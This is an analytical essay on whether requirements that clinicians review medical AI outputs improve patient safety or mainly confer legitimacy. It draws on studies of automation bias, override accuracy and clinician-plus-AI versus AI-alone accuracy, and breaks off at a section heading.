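# Whether human-in-the-loop requirements in medicine serve safety or only legitimacy

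## What do the rules require, and what could they be for?

Medical AI systems read scans, estimate risks and recommend treatments. Many of the bodies that write rules for these systems ask for a human in the loop, meaning that a person, usually a doctor, must review or approve an AI's output before it affects a patient. This requirement could serve two purposes. The doctor may catch the AI's errors and so spare patients harm. The doctor's involvement may also make patients willing to accept the AI and give them somebody who answers for the result, even if the doctor never catches an error. Studies of accuracy provide evidence about the first purpose but not the second.

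### A signature on a chest X-ray

Aidoc, a company that makes imaging software, is developing an AI that examines a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings and drafts the written report. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the system its breakthrough designation in June 2026. That status speeds up the agency's review of a device but does not clear it for sale. Suppose a hospital adopts such a system and requires a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, to look at the X-ray and the draft and then sign the report before it goes any further. What does the signature achieve?

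*New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) covers preliminary results from November 2026, in which Aidoc compared radiologists who read with and without the AI's draft, across more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. Independent specialists, who did not know which reports had involved the AI, found discrepancies in 3.3% of the chest X-ray reports written with it and 4.8% of those written without it. This supports giving radiologists the draft, but it doesn't show what the signature adds, because radiologists did the reading in both groups.

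Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) come closer in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*. They ran a different commercial AI on 63,083 adult chest X-rays from five hospital sites of Britain's National Health Service, without using its output in anyone's care. The AI called 12,422 of the films normal, about 20%. Experts reviewed the cases where the AI and the radiologist's report disagreed, and found 31 clinically significant misses. That is 0.05% of all the films and about one in 400 of those the AI called normal. The second figure is more relevant to a patient whose film no radiologist will look at.

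This evidence covers only the AI's output, scored without any clinician's changes. To complete the comparison, we also need to know how many of those 31 abnormalities a radiologist would have caught after seeing the AI's verdict of "normal", and how many of the AI's correct verdicts the radiologist would have wrongly changed. We can't infer this from how radiologists perform unaided, because people tend to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias).

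Yet even a radiologist who caught none of the 31 might do something useful by signing, because the patient would have a named doctor to ask about the report and to hold responsible if it was wrong.

### Forms of oversight

"Oversight" covers several arrangements that differ in when a person looks and at what. *Humans in the Loop*, by the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), defines a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. In a medical example Price gave Michigan Law, a patient photographs a lesion on their arm. There is no human in the loop if an AI returns a diagnosis of precancer, but there is one if the AI flags the lesion and a dermatologist confirms the diagnosis. The signature on the X-ray report is this kind of oversight, since the report has no effect until the radiologist has reviewed it.

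In a looser arrangement, people act mainly as supervisors and step in only when necessary. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) calls this "human on the loop". In the X-ray department, a radiologist would watch the outgoing reports and stop any that looked odd, but most would go out without a doctor opening them.

Audits come later still, when a radiologist rereads a sample of finished reports days or months after they took effect. This is usually too late to help a patient who received a wrong report, but it can reveal that the AI is getting worse, so that the hospital can repair or withdraw it.

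Autonomous AI is AI whose output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the individual case. The Lithuanian company Oxipit already sells such a system for chest X-rays, called ChestLink, which holds a European CE mark, the sign that a product complies with EU law. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes autonomous reporting as an AI producing the final report with no involvement from a doctor. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a CE certificate for an AI that may clear some mammograms as normal on its own and must pass the rest to radiologists.

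Hospitals can still supervise or audit an autonomous AI. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) describes how Vara's monitoring software tracks cancer detection, recall rates and changes in the mammography equipment at each site. If those measures leave preset limits, the software can halt autonomous reading at that site and return every examination to radiologists. But when the AI reads autonomously, no clinician reviews the individual patient's case before the result counts.

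### Who asks for review

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), a *BMJ* analysis sharply critical of the idea, reports that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) uses the narrower term "physician-in-the-loop", meaning that a licensed physician must review all AI outputs, and keep final authority over them, before they affect care. *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (Physicians Practice, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the American Medical Association adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool under physician oversight. The association also wants regular audits of the AI tools that insurers use to review claims for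 care.

For the X-ray itself, the closest guidance is the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The College advises against communicating or permanently storing an AI's output unless a qualified physician, meaning one who could do the same reading without the AI, has incorporated it into the normal report. It also advises practices to log every time a clinician rejects or changes the AI's recommendation (an override) and to decide who has the authority to take an AI offline. The College announced that its Council approved the guidance at the 2026 annual meeting.

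The reasons given for requiring a human are mixed. In an earlier letter to the FDA, which AuntMinnie covered in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, the leaders of two American radiology societies opposed autonomous AI on safety grounds. They thought that algorithms as safe as the physicians they would replace were "a long way off". That kind of argument weakens as the systems improve.

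The World Medical Association calls physician judgment "both an ethical imperative and a practical necessity", and places final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment with the physician. It also accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently, "but always under human accountability". This exception fits poorly with a definition that covers all AI outputs. It also implies that a person can answer for an AI's work without reviewing each case. If so, accountability alone does not explain why the radiologist must sign every film.

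### The safety function and the legitimacy function

The safety function of review is the net reduction in harm to patients when a clinician reviews the AI's output, compared with using the same AI unreviewed. A radiologist can prevent harm by correcting the AI's misses, but a mistaken override, which replaces a correct AI output with a wrong one, can cause it, and so can the wait for a signature on a report. Delay matters particularly for chest X-rays because, as Storey and colleagues note, rising demand has already slowed reporting in many health systems.

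The legitimacy function of a clinician's involvement is to make patients accept the use of AI, or to make that use justified and answerable to them, whether or not the involvement reduces errors. Either effect can occur without the other.

Acceptance means that patients turn up for the X-ray, believe the report and follow the advice. Crootof and colleagues cite Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman's finding that people saw a decision as less legitimate when AI took a larger part in it. The decisions were legal ones, so the finding is only suggestive for medicine. Martin and Waldman also found that whether a person or an algorithm decided mattered far less than whether the data had been gathered for that particular decision or aggregated by a third party.

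Justification concerns whether patients have good reason to accept a decision. They do when someone answers for the decision, gives reasons for it and can be challenged on it. Establishing this requires evidence of how the hospital works, which an opinion survey cannot provide. The evidence has to show who is liable, whether the radiologist can explain the report's conclusions, and what happens when a patient disputes the report.

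A signature can produce acceptance with no justification behind it. Crootof and colleagues observe that a human in the loop may make a decision appear more legitimate whether or not the reasons that person gives are accurate. In a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, summarised by Pakenham-Walsh (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human-in-the-loop oversight in medicine functions "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". If patients trust a report because they think the radiologist studied the film, but the radiologist had no time to, their acceptance rests on a false belief. Justification can also fail to produce acceptance. A hospital could take full liability for an autonomous AI, explain every report on request and reread any film that a patient disputes, and some patients might still refuse to have a machine read their films.

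### Nine roles for the person in the loop

Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers who require a human in the loop rarely say what they want that human to do, so nobody can tell whether the requirement has worked. They list nine roles the human might play, and one person often fills several. They do not sort the roles by safety and legitimacy, but most fit fairly easily under one or the other.

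| Role | What the person is there to do | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, fit the output to the patient, counter bias | Safety |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Safety |
| Friction | Slow automated decisions down | Safety, unless the delay does more harm |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Legitimacy |
| Dignitary | Treat the patient as a person and not as data | Legitimacy |
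| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | Legitimacy, as acceptance only |
| Accountability | Carry responsibility or liability | Both |
| Interface | Link the system to the people who use it | Both |
| Warm body | Keep a human job | Neither |

The corrective role includes supplying facts the AI lacked as well as catching its errors. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that calculates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption fails for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. The AI made no error on the facts it had, but a physician who knows the patient can adjust the estimate. A radiologist who remembers that a patient's odd shadow is an old surgical scar does the same.

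Accountability can serve safety as well as legitimacy, because a doctor who expects to answer for a report may read the film more carefully. In its degenerate form, it makes the doctor a "liability sponge", a term Crootof and colleagues borrow for a person who takes the blame for a system without any real power over what it does. Toro-Tobon and colleagues believe something similar is happening in medicine, as responsibility for AI safety moves from developers to doctors. They describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while the AI flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it and the AI was right, the patient's cancer goes untreated for longer and the doctor could be held liable for the delay.

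The physician's role as an interface between patient and AI only partly serves safety. When a physician turns a patient's vague complaint into precise medical terms, the AI gets better information, which makes care safer. Delivering bad news that the AI arrived at on its own makes the news easier to take but doesn't change the diagnosis.

Keeping doctors employed neither helps nor harms the patient. It belongs in the list because, as Crootof and colleagues note, people who want to protect their jobs often argue that they are needed to correct errors. They point to the American Medical Association's preference for the phrase "augmented intelligence". The World Medical Association uses the same phrase and openly says that it helps the profession with its advocacy. This is a reason to test the safety claim separately from the interest behind it, but it doesn't show that the associations are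 wrong.

The roles also require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons needs insight into how the AI reached its output but, Crootof and colleagues argue, no power to alter it. A liability sponge need only be present. A hospital that gives its radiologist a few seconds per film and a form to sign has equipped that person to do little more than take the blame. Price similarly told Michigan Law that double-checking a result and explaining it kindly to a patient are both worth doing but are different jobs.

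### The removal test

Comparing the same AI with and without human review can show which function the review serves. Removing the review should worsen patient outcomes if it serves safety. If it serves legitimacy, removal should reduce acceptance or accountability, even where outcomes do not worsen.

Studies fail to meet the "same AI" condition more often than any other. Aidoc's comparison is between radiologists working with the AI and radiologists working without it. To test what the radiologist's review adds, a study has to compare the AI with that review to the same AI without it. Everything else in the arrangement must stay fixed. If a clinic drops the radiologist's review and installs monitoring like Vara's on the same day, and outcomes don't get worse, the monitoring may have replaced what the radiologist used to do.

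Crootof and colleagues report something close to a removal test from outside medicine. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud, for a time with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of the accusations a human had reviewed. The gap suggests that review helped a great deal, though the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. Even so, a 44% error rate shows that review can help a lot and still leave a bad system in place.

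The legitimacy half of the test needs different evidence. To measure acceptance, researchers can ask patients or watch whether they still come. To assess accountability, researchers need to find out whether anyone still answers to the patient once the radiologist's name is gone from the report. Sometimes the hospital or the manufacturer could accept liability, and a doctor could explain any report that a patient questions. Where such an arrangement works, patients still need someone to answer for the AI, but that person or organization does not have to review each film.

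Four results are possible.

| Outcomes without review | Acceptance or accountability without review | What the review serves | In the X-ray case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsen | Falls | Both functions | The radiologist catches serious misses, and patients rely on having a doctor who answers for the report |
| Worsen | Holds | Safety only | The radiologist catches serious misses, but patients would trust an unsigned report, and the hospital would answer for it |
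| Hold or improve | Falls | Legitimacy only | The radiologist makes reports no safer, but patients would refuse unsigned ones or have nobody to challenge |
| Hold or improve | Holds | Neither | The signature costs time and gives the patient nothing |

A human-in-the-loop rule can serve different purposes for different AIs, or for the same AI over time. A radiologist's signature might serve both safety and legitimacy for a system that often misses small tumours, but only legitimacy for its successor, even though the wording of the rule stays the same.

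## Do clinicians who check an AI remove more errors than they add?

A radiologist who checks an AI's reports will correct some of its errors and introduce errors into some of its correct reports. Whether patients end up with fewer wrong reports depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how good the radiologist is. Simple arithmetic gives the exact condition, and recent experiments provide numbers for it.

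### The condition for a useful check

Let e be the share of cases the AI gets wrong. When the AI is wrong, the clinician has a chance d of correcting it. When the AI is right, the clinician has a chance f of making a mistaken override. After the review, some AI errors remain because the clinician missed them, and these make up e(1 − d) of all cases. The clinician has also introduced some new errors, which make up (1 − e)f. The final error rate is therefore

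e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

If an AI is wrong in a fraction e of cases, and the clinician reviewing it corrects a fraction d of its errors but wrongly changes a fraction f of its correct answers, then review lowers the error rate only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f, meaning the clinician corrects more errors than they introduce.

Suppose a clinician corrects 40% of the AI's errors and wrongly changes 2% of its correct outputs. Here is how 1,000 cases would turn out with a weaker AI and with a stronger one.

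| In 1,000 cases | AI wrong in 10% | AI wrong in 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the clinician corrects | 40 | 8 |
| Errors the clinician misses | 60 | 12 |
| Mistaken overrides | 18 | about 20 |
| Errors after review | 78 | about 32 |

The clinician is equally skilled in both columns, but review removes 22 errors from the weaker AI's work and adds about 12 to the stronger AI's. This is because the clinician has fewer errors to catch when the AI is better, and more correct outputs to wrongly change. Review adds as many errors as it removes when the AI's error rate is f/(d + f), which here is just under 5%.

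The chest X-ray AI that Storey and colleagues tested had an error rate of about 0.25% on the films it called normal, well below that point. A radiologist with the skills assumed above would catch about 12 of its 31 significant misses, but would add about 248 false alarms if they reported an abnormality on 2% of the roughly 12,400 films that were truly clear. The total number of errors would rise unless f stayed below about 0.1%.

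Errors differ in severity, which this count ignores. Twelve cancers caught early could easily be worth 248 unnecessary follow-up scans. The condition therefore needs a weight for severity on each side. With the 2% AI in the table, the clinician introduces about two and a half errors for every one corrected, so review still reduces harm if the average corrected error is more than two and a half times as harmful as the average introduced one. Severity can also count against review, because a clinician may mistakenly dismiss a cancer that the AI had correctly found. Defending review on grounds of severity therefore requires evidence that clinicians correct worse errors than they introduce, which a count of overrides doesn't provide.

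### How often overrides are right

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, counted the outcomes when clinicians and an AI disagreed. At a hospital in Seoul, three professors of otology and ten residents classified 100 endoscope images of the ear, each showing a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. They first worked unaided and then, three months later, classified the same images with the AI's answer on the screen. The AI was right on 95 of the 100.

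In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the clinician's original diagnosis differed from the AI's. On the second reading, clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33.

The AI was right in between 64 and 69 of the remaining 71. In the other two to seven, the clinician and the AI made different mistakes about the same image, which was possible because there were three answers to choose from. Yi and colleagues do not give the split, but this range follows from their totals. The AI misread five images, which makes 65 readings across 13 clinicians, and the other results account for all but two to seven of those. Clinicians made roughly two mistaken overrides for every correct one.

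The doctors rejected about a fifth of the AI's conflicting recommendations, and most of those rejections were wrong. Professors were right in 11 of their 26 rejections, senior residents in 14 of 30 and junior residents in 8 of 48, so seniority helped less than one might hope. A hospital that logged only how often its doctors disagreed with the AI would have missed these errors and could have mistaken the rejection rate for healthy independence.

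A larger and better designed trial, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases with and without an AI, four weeks apart. The trial randomly assigned which pathologists used the AI first. The tasks included distinguishing tumours that began in the lung from tumours that had spread there, and identifying where a spreading tumour began. The AI was wrong on 15 cases, which gave 120 readings across the eight pathologists. Pathologists reached the correct diagnosis in 26 of those readings (21.7%) and gave the AI's wrong answer in 93 (77.5%).

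Guo and colleagues rightly treat the 77.5% as a warning, but the readings in which the AI was correct affect the total number of errors more. The pathologists' final diagnosis was wrong in 344 of these 5,144 readings (6.7%), so they mistakenly overrode the AI about 13 times for every AI error they corrected.

Both studies contain enough detail to fill in the formula.

| | Ear endoscopy | Lung pathology |
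|---|---|---|
| Readings with the AI | 1,300 | 5,264 |
| AI error rate (e) | 5% | 2.3% |
| AI errors corrected (d) | 51–58% | 21.7% |
| Correct outputs changed to wrong ones (f) | about 8% | 6.7% |
| Errors in the AI's output | 65 | 120 |
| Errors in the clinicians' final diagnoses | 129 | 438 |
| AI error rate above which review would help | 12–13% | about 24% |

In the ear study, the mistaken overrides (f) include 33 readings in which the clinician had originally agreed with a correct AI and then gave a different, wrong answer three months later. Yi and colleagues attribute these to ordinary inconsistency. Even without them, mistaken overrides outnumber corrections. Neither study graded errors by harm. In the lung trial, review would have reduced total harm only if the corrected errors had been, on average, at least about 13 times as harmful as the introduced ones.

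The AI helped the pathologists a great deal. They were right in 91.7% of readings with it and 83.2% without it. But their review didn't reduce the number of errors in the AI's output.

A poor result on one task also doesn't mean that review will fail on another. When the lung system predicted from the primary tumour whether cancer had reached the lymph nodes, it was wrong for 103 of 386 consecutive patients, about 27%. At that error rate, pathologists who corrected and spoiled its output at the rates in the table would remove slightly more errors than they added. The values of d probably wouldn't carry over exactly, since they come from 5 ear images and 15 lung cases. But a rule that requires review of every output from a system covers both tasks where review removes more errors than it adds and tasks where it adds more than it removes.

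### Whether explanations help clinicians choose

In both studies, the AI gave its answer without reasons. A reviewer who can see the reasoning might be better at telling good advice from bad, which would raise d and lower f.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans, typing the diagnosis in their own words. Some worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, in one of three formats. A "standard" answer gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. A "differential" answer listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. A "chain-of-thought" answer gave step-by-step reasoning leading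 to one diagnosis.

| Format of the advice | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | Radiologists rejected a correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25–31% | 10–19% |
| Differential (first diagnosis listed) | 63–80% | 12–25% |
| Chain of thought | 30% | 6–9% |

The ranges reflect whether the explanation accompanying the diagnosis was correct. Radiologists given the five-item list followed wrong diagnoses more than twice as often as those in the other groups. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of diagnoses outside it. Radiologists given chain-of-thought reasoning did best overall and were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone.

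The 70% who did not follow GPT-4's errors in the chain-of-thought group are an upper limit on d, because a radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. The formats are also less comparable than they appear in the table. GPT-4 made four errors when it reasoned step by step and seven when it ranked a list, so the groups faced different mistakes. When the researchers kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, chain of thought no longer had a significant advantage.

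An earlier experiment, published in 2023, also gave reason to doubt that explanations help. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), an ordinary AI with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Explanations did not undo the damage, and clinicians mostly failed to use the evidence of bias in them. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* points out that the biased AI's explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

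### When both are wrong about the same case

A clinician who follows a wrong AI might have made the same mistake without it because they also found the case hard, so the error does not by itself show deference.

In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue that before hospitals adopt a language model, they should measure how often it and their clinicians are wrong on the same cases. In their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 7.

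The model in this example makes 75 errors, and an unaided clinician would get 60 of those cases right. If the clinician learns nothing new from seeing the model's answer, they can catch at most those 60, so d can't be higher than 80%. If both error rates stayed the same but all 75 of the model's errors were among the 95 cases the clinician gets wrong, the clinician would have almost no chance of catching any of them, and no one could tell this from the two error rates.

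In the lung trial, the pathologists were often wrong on the same cases as the AI. This could be measured because every pathologist also read every case without the AI. They were wrong in 16.8% of these unaided readings overall, but on the cases the AI got wrong, they were wrong in 86 of 120, or 72%. If their errors had been unrelated to the AI's, they would have been wrong in about 20.

So only 34 readings remained in which the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right without it. In 12 of these, the pathologist switched to the AI's wrong answer. That proportion is worrying, but the problem is much smaller than the figure of 77.5% suggests. Most of the AI's errors went uncorrected because the cases were hard for everybody, and telling pathologists to trust the AI less would not have helped with those.

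*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used another way to distinguish doctors deferring to an AI from doctors reaching the same diagnosis on their own. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them and produced diagnoses, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only 140. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) if the suggestion was visible and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) if it was hidden.

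The difference was not statistically significant (P = .09). After adjustment it was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about −3 to 37, so the data are consistent with anything from no automation bias to a great deal of it. But automation bias can't account for the whole 56.9%, because doctors who never saw the AI's mistake made the same one two times in five. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, which probably raised that rate.

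Even very different reasoners can be expected to make some of the same errors, since some cases are hard for anyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 software experiment in which 27 independently written versions of one program failed together far more often than chance would predict. They also cite evidence that breast lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. However, a comparison on 2,133 written cases found that physicians' errors differed from language models' errors more than the models' errors differed from each other's. This supports having a human check, because a doctor may share many of an AI's errors but fewer than a second AI would.

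### Why clinicians miss errors they could have caught

Clinicians and the AI make some of the same errors, which limits how many of the AI's errors clinicians can catch. Automation bias lowers the share they catch, d, even further, because some clinicians abandon a correct judgement after seeing the AI's incorrect one.

In the best-known demonstration, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI but that the researchers had written themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

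| Radiologists' experience | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

People usually cite this study for d, in the right-hand column, but f, in the middle column, is also high. Every group rejected the correct rating nearly a fifth of the time. At these rates, review by inexperienced readers would have removed more errors than it added only if the AI had been wrong more than half the time. For very experienced readers, the break-even AI error rate was about 28%.

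Experience protected readers more fully in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries on 20 scans, with and without an AI that sometimes flagged harmless features. When the AI gave these false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% of scans as unremarkable, down from 63.3% without the AI. Very experienced readers didn't change their ratings.

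An AI can also mislead readers by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The cancers and the readers were the same in both conditions, so case difficulty can't explain the drop. The study was small, but it suggests that radiologists' unaided record on the chest X-rays that an AI calls normal probably overstates how many abnormalities they would find after seeing the AI's verdict.

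Training does not reliably prevent clinicians from being misled by wrong AI advice. Amoei and colleagues report a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. The group that received language-model advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The problem may not be limited to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

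Clinicians may also become less watchful over time if an AI rarely errs, and miss the few errors it makes. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people monitor highly reliable systems poorly, so this problem gets worse as the AI improves. A radiologist checking only the chest X-rays that a good AI calls normal might sign hundreds of reports between one significant AI miss and the next.

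In the formula, e and d can therefore fall together. In the worked example with the AI wrong in 2% of cases, suppose the clinician checks less carefully because the AI is reliable, and corrects only 20% of its errors instead of 40%. The total after review rises from about 32 errors to about 36, compared with 20 for the AI alone.

In a *JAMA* commentary, Julia Adler-Milstein, Donald Redelmeier and Robert Wachter argue that clinicians' vigilance is an unreliable way to keep AI safe and propose designs to support it, according to PSNet's summary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024). The experiments published since then are consistent with their view that vigilance is unreliable.

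AHRQ notes that automation bias is more likely under time pressure or a heavy workload. It adds that hospitals often bring in AI to lighten clinicians' workload, but clinicians may get that benefit by reviewing its output less carefully. Clinicians may review quickly even when no patients are waiting. In the ear study, they had up to a minute for each image and took a median of three seconds, with or without the AI.

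### Why clinicians reject correct advice

In every study above that measured f, clinicians rejected a substantial share of correct advice, so deference is not the only problem. If it were, f would be close to zero, because a clinician who always followed the AI would never override it by mistake.

Distrust of algorithms accounts for some of this. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement from five radiology societies, describes "algorithmic aversion", the tendency to discount information because it comes from a machine, as the opposite of automation bias. Both tendencies can exist in one department, and even in one doctor on different days, so a campaign against either may make the other worse. A hospital that urges its radiologists to be more sceptical will probably get more corrections and more mistaken overrides, which reduces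 errors overall only if the added corrections outnumber the added mistakes.

Clinicians' ordinary confidence in their own wrong answers seems to matter at least as much. In 324 of the 344 mistaken overrides in the lung trial, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI and wasn't persuaded by its correct answer. To the pathologist, this feels the same as catching an AI error. The junior residents in the ear study had the weakest judgement of their own, and 40 of the 48 times they rejected the AI's answer, their diagnosis was wrong.

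Clinicians also turn down good advice for reasons unrelated to whether they believe it. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical case of a nurse practitioner, two years out of training, who sees a correct recommendation to start a heart-failure drug. He knows that the guidelines support it, but he has never started the drug on his own, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. The record shows an override, but this reflects his lack of confidence in his own skills and is weak evidence about the quality of the recommendation.

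The best-known statistic about overrides is how often they happen, which alone doesn't show whether doctors were right to override. Clinical decision support has warned doctors about drug interactions, allergies and doses for decades, and Singh and colleagues cite a systematic review in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. An override rate of 90% could come from careful doctors who dismiss useless warnings, or from tired ones who click past everything. To find out which, reviewers have to go back to the patients' records and judge whether each override was appropriate.

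Singh and colleagues sort overrides by cause: lack of skill, private knowledge about the patient, genuine clinical disagreement, practical obstacles such as lack of time, and a local protocol that takes precedence. A doctor who overrides because the patient has admitted to not taking their tablets is doing what one would want from a human in the loop, while one who postpones a correct recommendation because the appointment has run over may be doing harm. The log entry is the same in both cases. Acceptances are no easier to interpret, since a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations may have examined hardly any of them.

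### What the experiments cannot settle

Most of these experiments contain far more AI errors than a hospital would tolerate. In the 2023 mammography study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in the trial of trained physicians, half of the cases contained planted errors. Test sets often overrepresent disease as well. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used one cancer for every healthy case. In a large Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, radiologists using standard reading found about five cancers per 1,000 women.

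Researchers do this because an AI that errs once in 400 films would produce too few errors to study unless the experiment were enormous. But such experiments can at most estimate d and f, and the AI's error rate has to come from real use. In practice, d may be lower than in the laboratory, because people who keep meeting errors have reason to stay alert. It could also be higher, because no patient depended on these readings, and a doctor who will have to answer for a report may look harder.

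The ear and lung studies used the AIs' own mistakes rather than planted errors, but they have other selection problems. Yi and colleagues discarded every image on which their two expert labellers disagreed, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. They also left out completely normal ears, which are common in practice. All the clinicians read the images unaided first and with the AI three months later, so the extra experience may have influenced the results.

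Nearly all of these studies also gave the doctor and the AI the same images or the same written case, so they leave out corrections based on information the AI wasn't given, such as an old surgical scar that explains an odd shadow. If doctors in real care often override the AI for that reason, and are right to, the experiments understate d. The understatement would be largest where the doctor knows the patient well, which is more likely in general practice than in a radiology reading room.

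Finally, these clinicians were receiving advice, while many of the rules require clinicians to check a decision. The pathologists in the lung trial had to make their own diagnosis with the AI's answer in view, but a radiologist with a drafted X-ray report has to decide whether to sign it. Disagreeing with the draft takes more work than approving it with one click. That could easily lower d, because a radiologist who never forms an independent view has nothing to compare with the draft. It could also lower f, because most of the lung trial's mistaken overrides came from pathologists who held on to their own wrong diagnosis, and someone who is only approving a draft may not have formed one. It is not known which would fall further, so the net effect of requiring a signature is also unknown.

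## Is a clinician working with an AI more accurate than the AI alone?

The ear and lung studies used images, but researchers have run similar experiments with language models and written cases. In several of these experiments, they also scored the model's own answers, which allows a direct comparison between doctors working with an AI and the AI alone.

### Two different comparisons

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors, most of them nephrologists in France, on difficult kidney cases. An answer counted as right if its top three diagnoses included the correct one. Doctors without AI were right 37.2% of the time, those who saw GPT-5's suggestions 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone 77.1%.

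Seeing GPT-5's suggestions raised the doctors' accuracy by about 20 percentage points, which is a good reason to give doctors the AI. But their final answers were still about 20 points less accurate than GPT-5's own. Only this second comparison is relevant to whether requiring a doctor improves safety. Without a separate score for GPT-5, the trial would have looked like a success for doctors and AI working together.

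*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" to mean that the pair does better than the person alone, and "synergy" to mean that it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The safety function requires only that the pair do better than the AI alone, which is slightly different from either. A pair could meet that requirement and still do worse than an unaided doctor. Review would then make the AI safer, but patients would be better off without the AI.

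Many studies compare clinicians using AI only with clinicians working without it, not with the AI alone. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 84 doctors to diagnose rare diseases using either the internet alone or the internet and a model called RaDaR. The doctors with RaDaR were more accurate, but when they were wrong, they were more often highly confident. Sánchez likewise looked for studies of clinicians with and without AI, and excluded tests of an algorithm without a clinician.

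*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* defends this choice, arguing that in practice it matters most whether doctors do better with AI than without it, and that this comparison fits regulators' requirements for human oversight. That is sensible advice for a company that is allowed to sell its product only as an assistant, but it can't help a regulator decide whether to keep the requirement, because it assumes the requirement is in place.

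### What the three-way trials found

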